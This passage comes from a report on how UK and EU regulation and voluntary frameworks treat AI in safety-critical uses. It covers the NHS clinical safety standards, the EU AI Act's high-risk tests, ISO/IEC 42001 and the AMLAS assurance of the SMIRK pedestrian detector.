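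Deaths are too rare to make the comparison with human drivers easy to test. About 1,600 people die on British roads each year, over some 330 billion vehicle miles, or roughly five deaths per billion miles. By the calculation used earlier for the pressure vessel, a company that wanted 95% confidence of doing no worse would need to drive about 3 ÷ 0.000000005 = 600 million miles without a death. It would have to start again, or at least justify not doing so, after any major software update. Injuries and minor collisions are more common, so they can be compared sooner, but a vehicle could have few minor collisions and still handle a rare emergency badly. An authorisation will also have to rest on other evidence, such as simulations, track tests and the developer's safety case.

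Most of the Act needs further regulations before it can operate. In June 2025 the government aimed to implement it in full in the second half of 2027, and planned to allow small commercial pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026. On that timetable, a company preparing its evidence in 2026 was working towards safety principles that were not yet final.

### Health

In English healthcare, two regimes can apply to the same software. The NHS clinical safety standards cover the product and the place where staff use it, and medical device law covers the manufacturer's stated purpose for it.

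DCB0129 requires the manufacturer of a health IT system to carry out a clinical risk management process and record it in a plan, a hazard log and a safety case report. DCB0160 requires the organisation that deploys the system to do the same for its own setting. Under both standards, a Clinical Safety Officer, who is a registered clinician with suitable training, must oversee the work. If the Wigan trust both built and deployed its deterioration model, it would have both sets of duties. The manufacturer's file would cover problems such as the model filling in normal values for missing tests, and the hospital's file would cover what happens on a night shift when nobody has time to take observations.

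The standards have no separate trigger for AI, so a neural network and a simple scoring rule go through the same process if clinicians use them in patient care. This avoids arguments about what counts as AI, but the Clinical Safety Officer must work out how to treat a model that changes after retraining. Organisations need only "have regard to" the standards. Unless a supplier needs a Clinical Authority to Release, the manufacturer and the hospital usually each accept their own remaining risk.

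Medical device law gives a stronger power to refuse products, but the power doesn't cover all of them. Under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating a disease. A program that marks possible tumours on X-rays would qualify, but one that only stores the X-rays usually would not. Manufacturers of devices in Class I, the lowest-risk class, can generally assess their own products and register them with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). In the higher classes, an independent "approved body" must issue a certificate before the manufacturer can sell the device.

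The class therefore matters almost as much as whether the software is a device. The British rules predate modern machine learning, and much software still falls into Class I. The MHRA has planned for several years to move more of it into higher classes, which would require an independent assessor to review it before it reaches patients. Until that happens, a hospital that sees "registered with the MHRA" in a brochure should ask for the device's class, because registration alone doesn't mean anyone outside the company has examined the evidence.

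The MHRA has already strengthened the rules for devices in use. Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have had to follow more detailed requirements for collecting safety data after sale and report serious incidents sooner. The agency also runs AI Airlock, a programme in which developers and regulators work through problems with real products. In September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on a new framework for AI in healthcare, with recommendations due in 2026.

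A hospital needs its own safety assessment even when the software it buys has a device certificate. The certificate covers the product used for its stated purpose, but it cannot show that a particular ward has enough nurses to answer the alerts or that the hospital's data feed reports a patient's oxygen level correctly. The hospital should get the manufacturer's safety case report and check that its assumptions hold on the ward.

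### Central government

Government departments also use AI for services with no safety regulator, such as answering questions about benefits. The most practical general guidance is *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, by the Cross-Government Testing Community, a group of testers from across the public sector. The community published a beta version in June 2025 after a workshop that March, according to the Central Digital and Data Office's blog post *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025).

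The testing framework sets out principles, a list of qualities to test and nine modules of tests on subjects such as data, bias and resistance to attack, all of which departments can adapt. The community describes it as "not a checklist or a rigid standard" and says it "does not replace specific legal or regulatory requirements". A team can learn from the second statement that formal duties may exist elsewhere, but not how to recognise them or whom to contact.

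Safety is one of the qualities on the list, and means that the system does not harm life, property or the environment. The community recommends testing worst-case scenarios and checking safety mechanisms. It also says tests should cover the criteria in any existing standards, and gives ISO/IEC TR 5469 as an example. TR 5469 sets no requirements, so a department that wanted criteria to test against would need a standard such as IEC 61508.

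For AI that could endanger lives, the community calls for "exhaustive testing", possibly with formal verification or an external audit. The MAA's view that exhaustive testing is impossible is more convincing, at least for anything as complex as a neural network. Even if a team reads "exhaustive" as "very thorough", it should not assume that a long test report can replace a safety case. The community also says that safety issues found in testing must be fixed or "explicitly accepted by governance if not fixable". In a formal regime, the department's own managers might not have the authority to accept such a risk.

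The second central government framework has risk tiers. CDDO's *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), a reference operating model, sorts services into four:

| Tier | Typical services | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| R1, low | Searching content that isn't personal, internal lookups | Basic evaluation, usage logs, light privacy and security checks |
| R2, medium | Drafting assistants, non-binding guidance | Wider evaluation, a check for bias, limited red teaming, monitoring |
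| R3, high | Benefits triage, advice with real consequences for citizens | Formal validation, expert panels, full red teaming, human involvement |
| R4, critical | Decisions with legal or safety consequences, vulnerable people, statutory functions | Independent assurance, external audit, a kill switch, full traceability, re-certification every quarter |

CDDO issued version 1.0 of its reference model in May 2026 as a "reference release". CDDO writes that every public-sector AI service "must" meet seven commitments, including a named senior owner, privacy and equality assessments, and a tested way for people to override the system. But the model is not a law, so a supplier should ask whether the department buying its product has adopted it. In an overview, CDDO calls tier R1 "Minimal" and tier R4 "Eager", which come from a scale of how much risk an organisation is willing to take. A team that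 classified its service by that scale could get the wrong tier.

*Beyond accuracy* (2026), a review of 37 UK and EU documents on AI in public services, found that the documents leave providers and public bodies to choose measures and thresholds. CDDO's model does give default figures. At R4, a system should be right on at least 95% of test cases, with a gap of no more than three percentage points between protected groups. No more than 1% of its claims should be unsupported, and it should correctly refuse at least 98% of unsafe or out-of-scope requests. Departments can set stricter figures, but need a governance board's approval to relax them.

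These figures are useful for a benefits chatbot but far too weak for many safety functions. The shutdown function for the pressure vessel was allowed to fail at most once in 5,000 demands. A system that is right 95% of the time fails once in 20, which is 250 times as often. The comparison is rough, because not every wrong answer is dangerous, but a team that saw "R4, passed" on a report about a safety system could be badly misled.

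Even for ordinary services, CDDO asks teams to report the uncertainty interval around a score but does not say whether the whole interval must be above the 95% floor. A system that gets 380 of 400 test cases right scores exactly 95%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 93% to 97%. A cautious team would require the whole interval to be above the floor, or run more tests.

The word "re-certification" can also mislead, because it refers to a useful internal check rather than certification by an independent body. In CDDO's list of responsibilities, the service's senior owner is accountable for it, a technologist on the project carries it out, and the assurance board is only consulted. R4 services also need independent assurance and an external audit, and the buyer should find out what each covered.

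If a supplier updates the model behind an R4 service, CDDO requires the department to halt the service until the team has tested the new version and the senior owner has signed it off. This protects users from an untested model, but halting the service can also be dangerous. If the service helps decide which emergency calls need an ambulance, the department needs a manual procedure, and enough trained staff to run it, before the supplier makes any change.

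None of the R4 controls requires a team to refer a safety-critical service to a safety regulator, carry out a hazard analysis or produce a safety case. Like the UK government's introductory guide to AI assurance, the model leaves the team to find out about those duties itself. When a service receives a safety-related R4 rating, the department should therefore ask which regulator or standard applies and write the answer in the same record as the rating.

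### Handover points

| Framework and status in late 2026 | Who must use it | What the top level requires | Where safety passes to a formal regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSP 936 Part 1; November 2024 version | Ministry of Defence staff, and suppliers through their contracts | For major risks and above, an agreed record of why AI is preferable (recommended) | New hazards go to system-level safety processes; Def Stan 00-056 and 00-055 apply "where appropriate" |
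| MAA/RN/2025/04; guidance since October 2025 | Organisations that the MAA regulates should follow it | MAA agreement to the assurance approach for certified aircraft and air traffic equipment | Already inside the formal regime; evidence goes into the safety case |
| Nuclear site licence conditions; in force | Licensed operators | The regulator's permission for the most significant changes, where it requires this | No AI clause; the operator's safety case covers AI like any other equipment |
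| Automated Vehicles Act 2024; full implementation planned for the second half of 2027 | Companies that want authorisation for a self-driving vehicle | Authorisation by the transport secretary | When the vehicle is meant to drive without a person monitoring it |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160; in use, under revision | Manufacturers and health organisations in England, which must "have regard to" them | Hazard log, safety case report and Clinical Safety Officer; a Clinical Authority to Release for some suppliers | Already a safety regime; no AI clause |
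| Medical Devices Regulations 2002; in force, under reform | Manufacturers of medical devices | A certificate from an approved body in the higher classes | When the manufacturer intends the software for a medical purpose |
| Cross-government testing framework; beta published June 2025 | Nobody; public bodies can adapt it | "Exhaustive testing", possibly with formal verification or external audit | No specific handover; it "does not replace" legal or regulatory requirements |
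| Public-sector reference operating model; version 1.0, May 2026 | Written for all public-sector AI services, as a reference model | Independent assurance, external audit and quarterly re-certification | None in the R4 controls |

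## International frameworks and laws that separate the two

British frameworks often leave a team to find its safety duties in another document, but the European Union has written a test for high-risk systems into law. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts most of its duties on these systems and has separate rules for general-purpose models. A system can be high-risk because it affects the safety of a regulated product, or because people use it for a sensitive purpose such as hiring. British suppliers also need to know the test, because the Act's scope clause, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers any provider that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based.

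### What counts as a safety component

In July 2026 the EU reworded the definition of "safety component" in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. A component of a product or AI system now qualifies in either of two cases:

- Its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property.
- Its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property.

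The provider controls the first case, because it states the purpose in its instructions and sales material, but it has much less control over the second. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Saving gas is not a safety function, but the software is still a safety component if a fault in it could produce carbon monoxide or start a fire. Software that only schedules heating around a family's habits is not a safety component if the worst result of a fault is a cold house or a higher bill.

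"Malfunction" includes wrong outputs as well as crashes. The European Commission lists missed detections, false alarms, late responses and performance that drifts over time as malfunctions. This matters for machine learning because a model can miss a person even when its software runs exactly as written.

The amended Act also provides that AI used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, performance or quality control is not a safety component. This excludes AI that improves a washing machine's spin cycle, but not the AI in the gas appliance, because another new clause covers any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

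The Commission published its draft in May 2026, before the amendment, but the draft and the amendment are consistent on these points. A companion chapter, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a software vendor's guide, reports that the Commission intended to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

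### The two routes to high risk

Being a safety component is not enough to make a system high-risk. Under Article 6(1), two conditions must both hold:

1. The AI system is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, under one of the EU product laws in Annex I of the Act. These laws cover machinery, lifts, toys, medical devices, cars and aircraft, among other things.
2. That product law requires a third-party conformity assessment. In most sectors the third party is a "notified body", an independent organisation that a national government has authorised to assess products.

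Some dangerous AI therefore falls outside the high-risk rules. The Commission's draft describes software that aims a farm sprayer and could spray a bystander by mistake. That software may well be a safety component, but if the law lets the manufacturer assess that kind of sprayer itself, the second condition isn't met. The sprayer must still meet the ordinary safety requirements for machinery, even if its software isn't high-risk under the AI Act.

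Notified bodies don't examine every high-risk product. Some product laws let manufacturers of riskier products assess their own work if they follow harmonised standards, which are European standards that give a legal presumption of compliance. The Commission's draft treats these products as meeting the second condition, whichever procedure the manufacturer chooses. Under the amended Act, adding high-risk AI doesn't force a manufacturer to use a notified body if the product law allows an alternative.

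The other route, Article 6(2), is based on the uses in Annex III rather than on products. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* lists these uses as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) explains that systems are exempt if they pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider that relies on this exemption must still document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database.

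### Adding AI checks to a product assessment

For products in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, such as medical devices, lifts and toys, the Act's requirements become part of the existing assessment, so the provider does not go through a second procedure.

If the developers of the Wigan ward model sold it in the EU, medical device law there would probably require a notified body to assess it, because doctors and nurses would use it to make decisions about seriously ill patients. The same body would then check whether the model met the AI Act's requirements, including those on training data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. An AI assurance provider would also examine several of these subjects, but the notified body can refuse a certificate.

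Existing notified bodies can do this work if authorities have already checked certain aspects of their competence and independence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Manufacturers that can avoid using a notified body by following harmonised standards may do so only if they also follow harmonised standards, or equivalent EU specifications, for all the AI requirements. The EU cites late standards as one reason for postponing the rules. If the AI standards are still incomplete when the rules start to apply, some manufacturers that used to assess their own products will have to pay for an outside assessment.

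By August 2027 the Commission must also specify where a Section A law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act, so that providers can skip the overlapping requirement.

### Aviation, road vehicles and machinery

Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to aircraft and road vehicles, which are listed in Section B. Both already need approval from specialist authorities, and a second set of checks could conflict with the first. A lane-keeping system can be high-risk under Article 6(1), but vehicle law sets the maker's duties, and the maker uses that industry's standards, such as ISO/PAS 8800 for AI in road vehicles.

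Instead, the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when writing new rules for these sectors. For aviation, the EU says this must not interfere with existing authorities and procedures. The 2026 amendment added several parts of aviation law that the original Act had missed, but set no deadline for the new aviation rules.

The same amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B, on stricter terms. The Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery law. These must "reflect" the relevant parts of the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028. A manufacturer of industrial robots will therefore find its AI duties in one law, once the Commission has written them.

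### A camera that stops a press

A camera system that stops a factory press when a worker's hand enters the danger zone is a safety component, because its purpose is to prevent injury. The Commission's draft gives a very similar example, a vision system that detects people in a robot's work area and triggers a safe stop.

For the second condition, the manufacturer has to look at the European Union's machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). A European Parliament summary of the law lists six categories of machinery that must have a third-party assessment. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. Another is machinery with such a system built in, according to Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation. It therefore makes little difference whether the camera is a separate product or part of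 the press.

The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a model that no longer learns. Intertek's *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* argues that even a pre-trained model may qualify if it adapts during operation. Intertek sells testing services, so it has an interest in a broad reading. On a narrow reading, a frozen hand detector falls into the ordinary category of devices that detect people, and the manufacturer can assess it without a notified body by following harmonised standards specific to that category. The camera is likely to be high-risk on either reading, but outside assessment is guaranteed only on the broad one.

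A cautious manufacturer would use a notified body. The regulation gives uncertainty about how to assess a new technology's risks as one ground for requiring third-party assessment, and that uncertainty clearly exists for neural networks in safety functions. The manufacturer can have the notified body examine a representative design, approve the company's whole quality system, or check an individual machine. In each case the body's number appears after the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that the product complies with EU law, so a buyer can tell from the label whether an outside body took part.

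The assessor will need the system's stopping time as well as its detection rate. Engineers commonly assume that a hand approaches at 2 metres per second. If the camera, software and brakes together take 0.2 seconds to stop the press, the camera must detect the hand at least 0.4 metres from the danger point. A software update that adds 0.05 seconds increases that distance to 0.5 metres, even if the new model recognises hands better.

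### A recruitment filter

Suppose the supplier of the recruitment tool from the depot example sells it to an employer in Rotterdam. The tool is not part of a regulated product and is unlikely to injure anyone, so Article 6(1) does not apply. But filtering job applications is one of the employment uses listed in Annex III, so the tool is high-risk under Article 6(2).

The exemption is unlikely to apply. A program that only converts CVs into a common format might qualify, because it does a narrow clerical task. A program that scores applicants builds a profile of each person, and the Act never exempts an Annex III system that profiles people.

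The supplier has to manage risks, check its data for bias, write technical documentation and design the tool so that people can oversee it, and then assess its own compliance. According to the amended Act, biometric systems are currently the only ones in Annex III that can need a notified body, so a CE mark on the recruitment filter represents the supplier's own judgement.

Outside scrutiny, if there is any, comes later. National authorities can investigate, and a body that enforces equality law can ask them for the supplier's documents. If those include the test records, the body could find a gap like the one at the depot, but by then applicants may already have lost the chance of a job.

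The 2026 amendment makes bias easier to test for. Employers and suppliers may now use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias if no other data will do and if they protect the sensitive data and later delete it. The Act does not set a pass mark such as the American four-fifths rule.

| | Press camera | Recruitment filter |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for high-risk status | Prevents injury, and is in a machinery category with compulsory or conditional third-party assessment | Used to select job applicants |
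| Route | Article 6(1) and Annex I | Article 6(2) and Annex III |
| Where the detailed AI duties are | Machinery law, once the Commission adds them | The AI Act |
| Who assesses it before sale | A notified body, or possibly the manufacturer if it follows harmonised standards | The supplier |
| When the AI duties apply | By 2 August 2028 | From 2 December 2027 |

### One risk process for injury and rights

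Although the Act sends the camera and the filter to different assessors, it requires each risk assessment to cover safety together with other concerns. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers to identify foreseeable risks to "health, safety or fundamental rights" in a single process that continues throughout the system's life. Matrix Requirements' *Risk Management under the AI Act* points out that safety risk management may be entirely new to companies that make recruitment or credit software. Makers of medical devices know how to analyse injuries but may never have analysed discrimination.

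Combining AI assurance and formal safety assessment can reveal problems that separate teams would miss. Suppose a hand detector recognises 99.9% of hands with lighter skin and 99% of hands with darker skin, and 90% of the test images show lighter skin. The overall detection rate is 99.81%, which would meet a target of 99.8%. But the system misses the hands of workers with darker skin ten times as often, which is unequal treatment and could also lead to someone losing a hand.

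Parts of Article 9 resemble a formal safety assessment. Providers must first reduce risks through design, then add controls, then give users information and training. They must also choose their metrics and thresholds before testing. But the remaining risk only has to be "judged to be acceptable", and the Act has no numerical limit for this or equivalent of the ALARP test. The supplier of the recruitment filter makes that judgement about its own product. Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, so it doesn't cover the risk that a hospital has too few nurses to answer alerts.

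Providers that already have a risk process under another EU law can add these duties to it. Keeping one hazard log makes sense, but providers should still mark which risks could injure someone, because those risks may have different acceptance criteria and a different person entitled to accept them.

### Dates now in force

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply in August 2026 for Annex III systems and August 2027 for products. The Commission proposed a delay on 19 November 2025, and the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The EU blamed the delay on late standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities.

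| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The new machinery law, including third-party assessment of "self-evolving" safety components |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for products under Article 6(1); by the same date, the AI requirements in machinery law |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

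The press camera may therefore need a notified body about 18 months before the AI-specific requirements apply, so a manufacturer that waits until 2028 to prepare will be late.

Older systems can be exempt from the high-risk duties. For example, a supplier that first sells its recruitment filter in November 2027 can keep selling the same version to private employers without meeting those duties until it significantly changes the design. Buyers should ask when the supplier first sold that version and whether it has changed since.

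### Voluntary frameworks

The EU's distinction between assurance and formal safety assessment determines who assesses a product and when, but not which subjects they consider. Voluntary frameworks seldom make even that distinction. The most widely used come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the international standards organisations and Singapore. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes another for the US Department of Defense.

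| Framework | Status | Place of safety | Where formal safety assessment begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | One of the reasons a system can be high-risk | Explicit for products, through Article 6(1); no separate safety assessment for Annex III uses |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | One of seven characteristics | Left to sector rules |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, with certification | One of the risks an organisation manages | Left to sector rules |
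| Singapore's AI Verify and assurance sandbox | Voluntary | One of 11 principles in AI Verify | Left to sector regulators |
| Framework by Kapusta and colleagues | Proposal | Part of a single assurance case | No separate line |

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. NIST defines a safe system as one that, under defined conditions, does not endanger life, health, property or the environment.

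NIST says that risks of death or serious injury call for the highest priority and the most thorough risk management. It recommends considering safety from the design stage, testing in realistic conditions, monitoring in real time and being able to shut the system down. It also advises teams to learn from fields such as transport and healthcare and to follow existing guidelines for their sector.

That advice is sensible, but it doesn't tell a team when a formal assessment is compulsory. NIST also lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance. The maker of the press camera could decide that one missed hand in 1,000 is tolerable, record that decision and follow the rest of the framework, and a notified body could still reject the camera.

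NIST added a profile for generative AI in July 2024. A year later, the White House's AI Action Plan called for a revision to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Such a revision would not change the advice about death and injury. NIST expects to hold a formal review, with input from AI specialists and users, by 2028.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

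ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its work on AI. The organisation must assess risks, consider how its systems affect people, audit itself and correct problems. A certificate means that an outside auditor found these arrangements in place within a stated scope, which may be only one department.

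The auditor examines samples of the organisation's work but does not test each product. At the press camera's manufacturer, the auditor might check that engineers followed the company's procedure for approving a new model, but the audit would not require anyone to test the camera with a dummy hand in the press. The standard also lets each organisation choose its own risk criteria. One company could accept one missed hand in 100 and another company one in 100,000, and both could obtain certificates if they followed their own procedures consistently.

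ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, reflects this limit. A certified company may not put the certification mark on a product or use it in a way that suggests the product itself complies. If a supplier is asked about the camera's safety and sends its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, it has not answered the question, because the certificate covers the supplier's management system.

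ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates, such as what their auditors must know about AI. It should make certificates more reliable, and it gives accreditation bodies such as UKAS specific requirements to check. But the audits still assess the organisation, and the certificate doesn't satisfy the EU's product requirements. European standards bodies have drafted a separate quality management standard, prEN 18286, for the AI Act.

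### Singapore's tests

Singapore's government launched AI Verify in 2022 to help companies test their AI against 11 principles, including safety, fairness and human oversight. The original toolkit has technical tests for fairness, explainability and robustness. It assesses safety by checking the company's processes, such as whether staff have assessed the risks and recorded how they reduced them. A company can therefore complete the safety part without anyone measuring how often its system endangers people.

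AI Verify has no pass mark, and its developers say it cannot guarantee that a system is completely safe. It lets companies support their own claims about a system, so it is closer to the UK's idea of AI assurance than to the EU's product assessments.

In 2025 Singapore also ran a pilot that matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, and in July it opened a continuing version, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. Both test real applications, unlike a management system audit. The tests can show, for example, whether a hospital's chatbot invents facts or reveals private data. But the testers cannot approve medical devices, so if the chatbot is one, the hospital or its supplier still has to meet the requirements of Singapore's Health Sciences Authority.

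### The American defence proposal

Kapusta and colleagues, who work for the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations that support it, oppose separate assessments. They think experts in safety, security, law and performance work in isolation and miss problems that span more than one field. A safety board might confirm that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable without realising that a misleading pattern placed in front of its camera could make it move dangerously. Security testers looking for ordinary software weaknesses might miss the same attack.

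Under this proposal, each project would write one assurance case. Its main claim is that the system will achieve its intended outcomes "without introducing unacceptable risks" while it operates within its defined scope. Evidence from existing safety, security and ethics reviews supports that claim, so teams don't have to repeat the tests. Developers may draw on IEC 61508, MIL-STD-882E and other safety standards, but choose their own risk assessment methods. Stakeholders must accept the case before the system counts as assured, and the team must keep checking the system while it is in use.

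Kapusta and colleagues' definitions merge AI assurance with formal safety assessment. They take "hazard" and "mishap" from MIL-STD-882E but replace its list of harms with the single word "harm", which they define to include undesirable effects on society and on "mission outcomes" as well as on people, property and the environment. Under this definition, a drone causes harm if it crashes into a soldier or if it returns without the photographs it was sent to take.

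Using the same words for everything makes it easier to see when one problem causes several kinds of damage, as the attack on the robot's camera would. But it could let a commander trade a risk of injury against a better chance of success without noticing that different rules apply. British policy in JSP 936 is safer on this point because it sends new hazards back to the people responsible for the whole system's safety. An American project could adopt the single assurance case and still keep a separate claim about injury, with its own tolerable limit and a named safety authority who can reject the claim.

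## Assessing an AI component within a safety case

A team that includes a machine learning component in a safety case follows the same steps as the engineers who assessed the pressure vessel. But the requirements and evidence are much harder to produce, because nobody writes down in detail how a learned component should behave.

### Why learned components are hard to assess

An engineer can specify the exact pressure at which a valve should close, but nobody can write an equally exact rule for which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian. If someone could, a developer would probably use conventional software instead. In its March 2026 report for the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Adelard argues that the training data is the real specification. Developers state a general aim, such as "identify people in this image", and collect labelled examples, and the training process determines the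 rest. If no example shows a person in a wheelchair, the specification has a gap that nobody will find by reading the documentation.

JSP 936 recognises that a reviewer cannot trace a requirement to particular lines of a trained model. This also makes errors harder to correct. A programmer who finds a fault in conventional code can usually fix it and retest the parts that the fix affects. Developers of a neural network have to change the data or the training process and retrain the model, which can alter its behaviour on every input. Even reordering the same training data can produce a significantly different model. After each change, the team has to repeat all its tests and perhaps some of its hazard analysis.

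Those tests also reveal less about a neural network than about ordinary software. Software testers concentrate on boundaries, such as pressures just above and below a limit, because they know how the program behaves between those boundaries. But a neural network can handle two similar images correctly and fail on one that lies between them.

The number of cases also grows quickly. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a system that recognises 43 types of road sign. With seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obstruction, there are 16,856 combinations. To have 95% confidence that the system misreads no more than one image in 1,000 in each combination, the developer would need about 3,000 images per combination without an error, by the 3/*p* rule, or about 50 million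 in total. Those combinations still don't include faded paint or a dirty lens.

Good development evidence can justify predicting a longer period of failure-free operation from the same test. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that if a system has run for *n* hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has about an even chance of running for another *n* hours without failing. If engineers already have strong reasons to think it has no dangerous faults, the same test can support a prediction for about 10*n* hours. Developers of neural networks seldom have such reasons, so they may be unable to claim the longer period.

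### AMLAS and a pedestrian detector

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) to organise the evidence for a learned component. Each of its six stages produces evidence and part of the safety argument. The method mainly suits models that learn from labelled examples before deployment. The team must take the tolerable level of risk from the safety assessment of the whole system, because AMLAS does not determine it.

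*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its developers warn against using it in a real vehicle. When a radar detects an object that the car will hit within 4 seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one and the image passes further checks, the car brakes. SMIRK's operational design domain (the conditions it is designed for) is a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with a speed limit of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even for this narrow domain, AMLAS required 34 documents, data sets and other items.

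In the scoping stage, the team decides how much of the vehicle's safety depends on the detector. SMIRK's developers identified two hazards. The car could miss a pedestrian, or it could brake hard for something that is not a pedestrian, which they call "ghost braking". Missing a pedestrian is more likely to be fatal, but the driver can still brake, whereas the driver can do almost nothing about ghost braking. AMLAS lets a team set less strict requirements for the AI when a person or another component can catch its errors, although the team must allow for automation bias.

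The next stage turns each hazard into safety requirements that a tester can measure. For a missed pedestrian, the sequence looks like this.

| Level | What SMIRK's developers specified |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The car does not brake for a pedestrian in its path |
| Vehicle requirement | Brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent |
| Detector's task | Identify the pedestrian when the radar predicts a collision within 4 seconds |
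| Measurable requirement | A miss rate of no more than 7% within 50 metres |
| Data requirement | Every type of pedestrian in the design domain, 10 to 100 metres away, standing still or moving at up to 15 km/h, including some who are partly hidden |
| Test requirement | Measure the miss rate on data the developers have not used, then test the braking of the complete simulated car |

Borg and colleagues based the 7% limit on earlier research. They took a related target, 93% accuracy, from an example in the AMLAS guidance, and then checked that it worked in their simulations. That is reasonable for a demonstration, but a carmaker should derive the number from a tolerable risk. Suppose a car is about to hit a pedestrian once in 100,000 hours of driving, the driver fails to brake one time in ten, and the company will tolerate one unbraked collision in 10 million hours. The brake may then miss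 at most:

0.0000001 ÷ (0.00001 × 0.1) = 0.1

A 10% miss rate would be low enough for driver assistance. If the company removes the driver, the limit falls to 1%, so the same detector could be far too weak.

An average can also hide the most dangerous errors. One detector with a 7% miss rate might miss each pedestrian in a few scattered images and detect them again a tenth of a second later. Another with the same miss rate might fail to detect seven of every 100 pedestrians in any image. To separate these cases, SMIRK also requires that in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, the detector misses a pedestrian in no more than one image. Five images take half a second, in which a car at 70 km/h travels nearly 10 metres.

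### Data, training and tests

In the data stage, the team has to show that its examples are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for predicting acute kidney failure whose training data was 93.6% from men, although doctors would use it for women too. SMIRK's developers generated 4,928 scenarios with people and 100 with shapes, such as cones, that the car should not mistake for people. Their simulator included no girls or female road workers, so they could not test how well the system detects either.

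The team splits the data into three sets. Developers train the model on one set and compare versions of it on another. They never see the third, the verification data, because they might otherwise tune the model to pass. The people who collect the verification data should look for realistic ways to make the model fail, including rare combinations such as fog, ice and an oncoming car on the wrong side of the road.

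The only child and the only road worker in SMIRK's data are in the verification set, so the final test shows whether the detector recognises kinds of people it never saw in training. That is a demanding test, but a carmaker would also want to train its detector on children and then test it on different ones. The verification data covers 1,848 scenarios with people but only three human figures, so the tests can show much more about the effects of distance, speed and angle than about how well the detector recognises the variety of people on real roads.

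During the learning stage, developers train several candidate models and record why they chose one. This choice affects safety, because a more sensitive detector will usually miss fewer pedestrians but cause more ghost braking. Borg and colleagues found that their formula for ranking models contained essential decisions of this kind, so the whole team had to agree on it. If no model meets the requirements, the team goes back a stage or two, for example to collect more pictures taken in bright sunlight.

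Next, in the verification stage, testers run the chosen model on the hidden data. If the developers use its failures to improve the model, the testers need new data for the next test. In the deployment stage, the team installs the model and tests the whole vehicle. A detector that works well on a powerful desktop computer may be too slow in a car, so SMIRK must process at least ten images a second while the simulation runs.

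SMIRK shows that a team outside York can complete all six stages and publish the result for others to inspect. But it took a lot of work to cover one pedestrian on an empty simulated road, which suggests that doing the same for a city would be very hard.

### Putting a monitor around the AI

A developer can try to show that the AI itself behaves well, as in AMLAS. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the trustworthiness perspective. They concentrate on the alternative, the dependability perspective, in which engineers assume as little as possible about the AI and rely on simpler components they fully understand. Most designs fall between the two. The MAA's advice to surround AI in aircraft with conventional safety monitors is closer to the dependability perspective.

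An AI-controlled drone that must stay inside a set area is an easy case to assess. A conventional navigation system tracks the drone's position and takes over at the boundary, so the engineers don't need to know why the AI flew there or prove that it never will.

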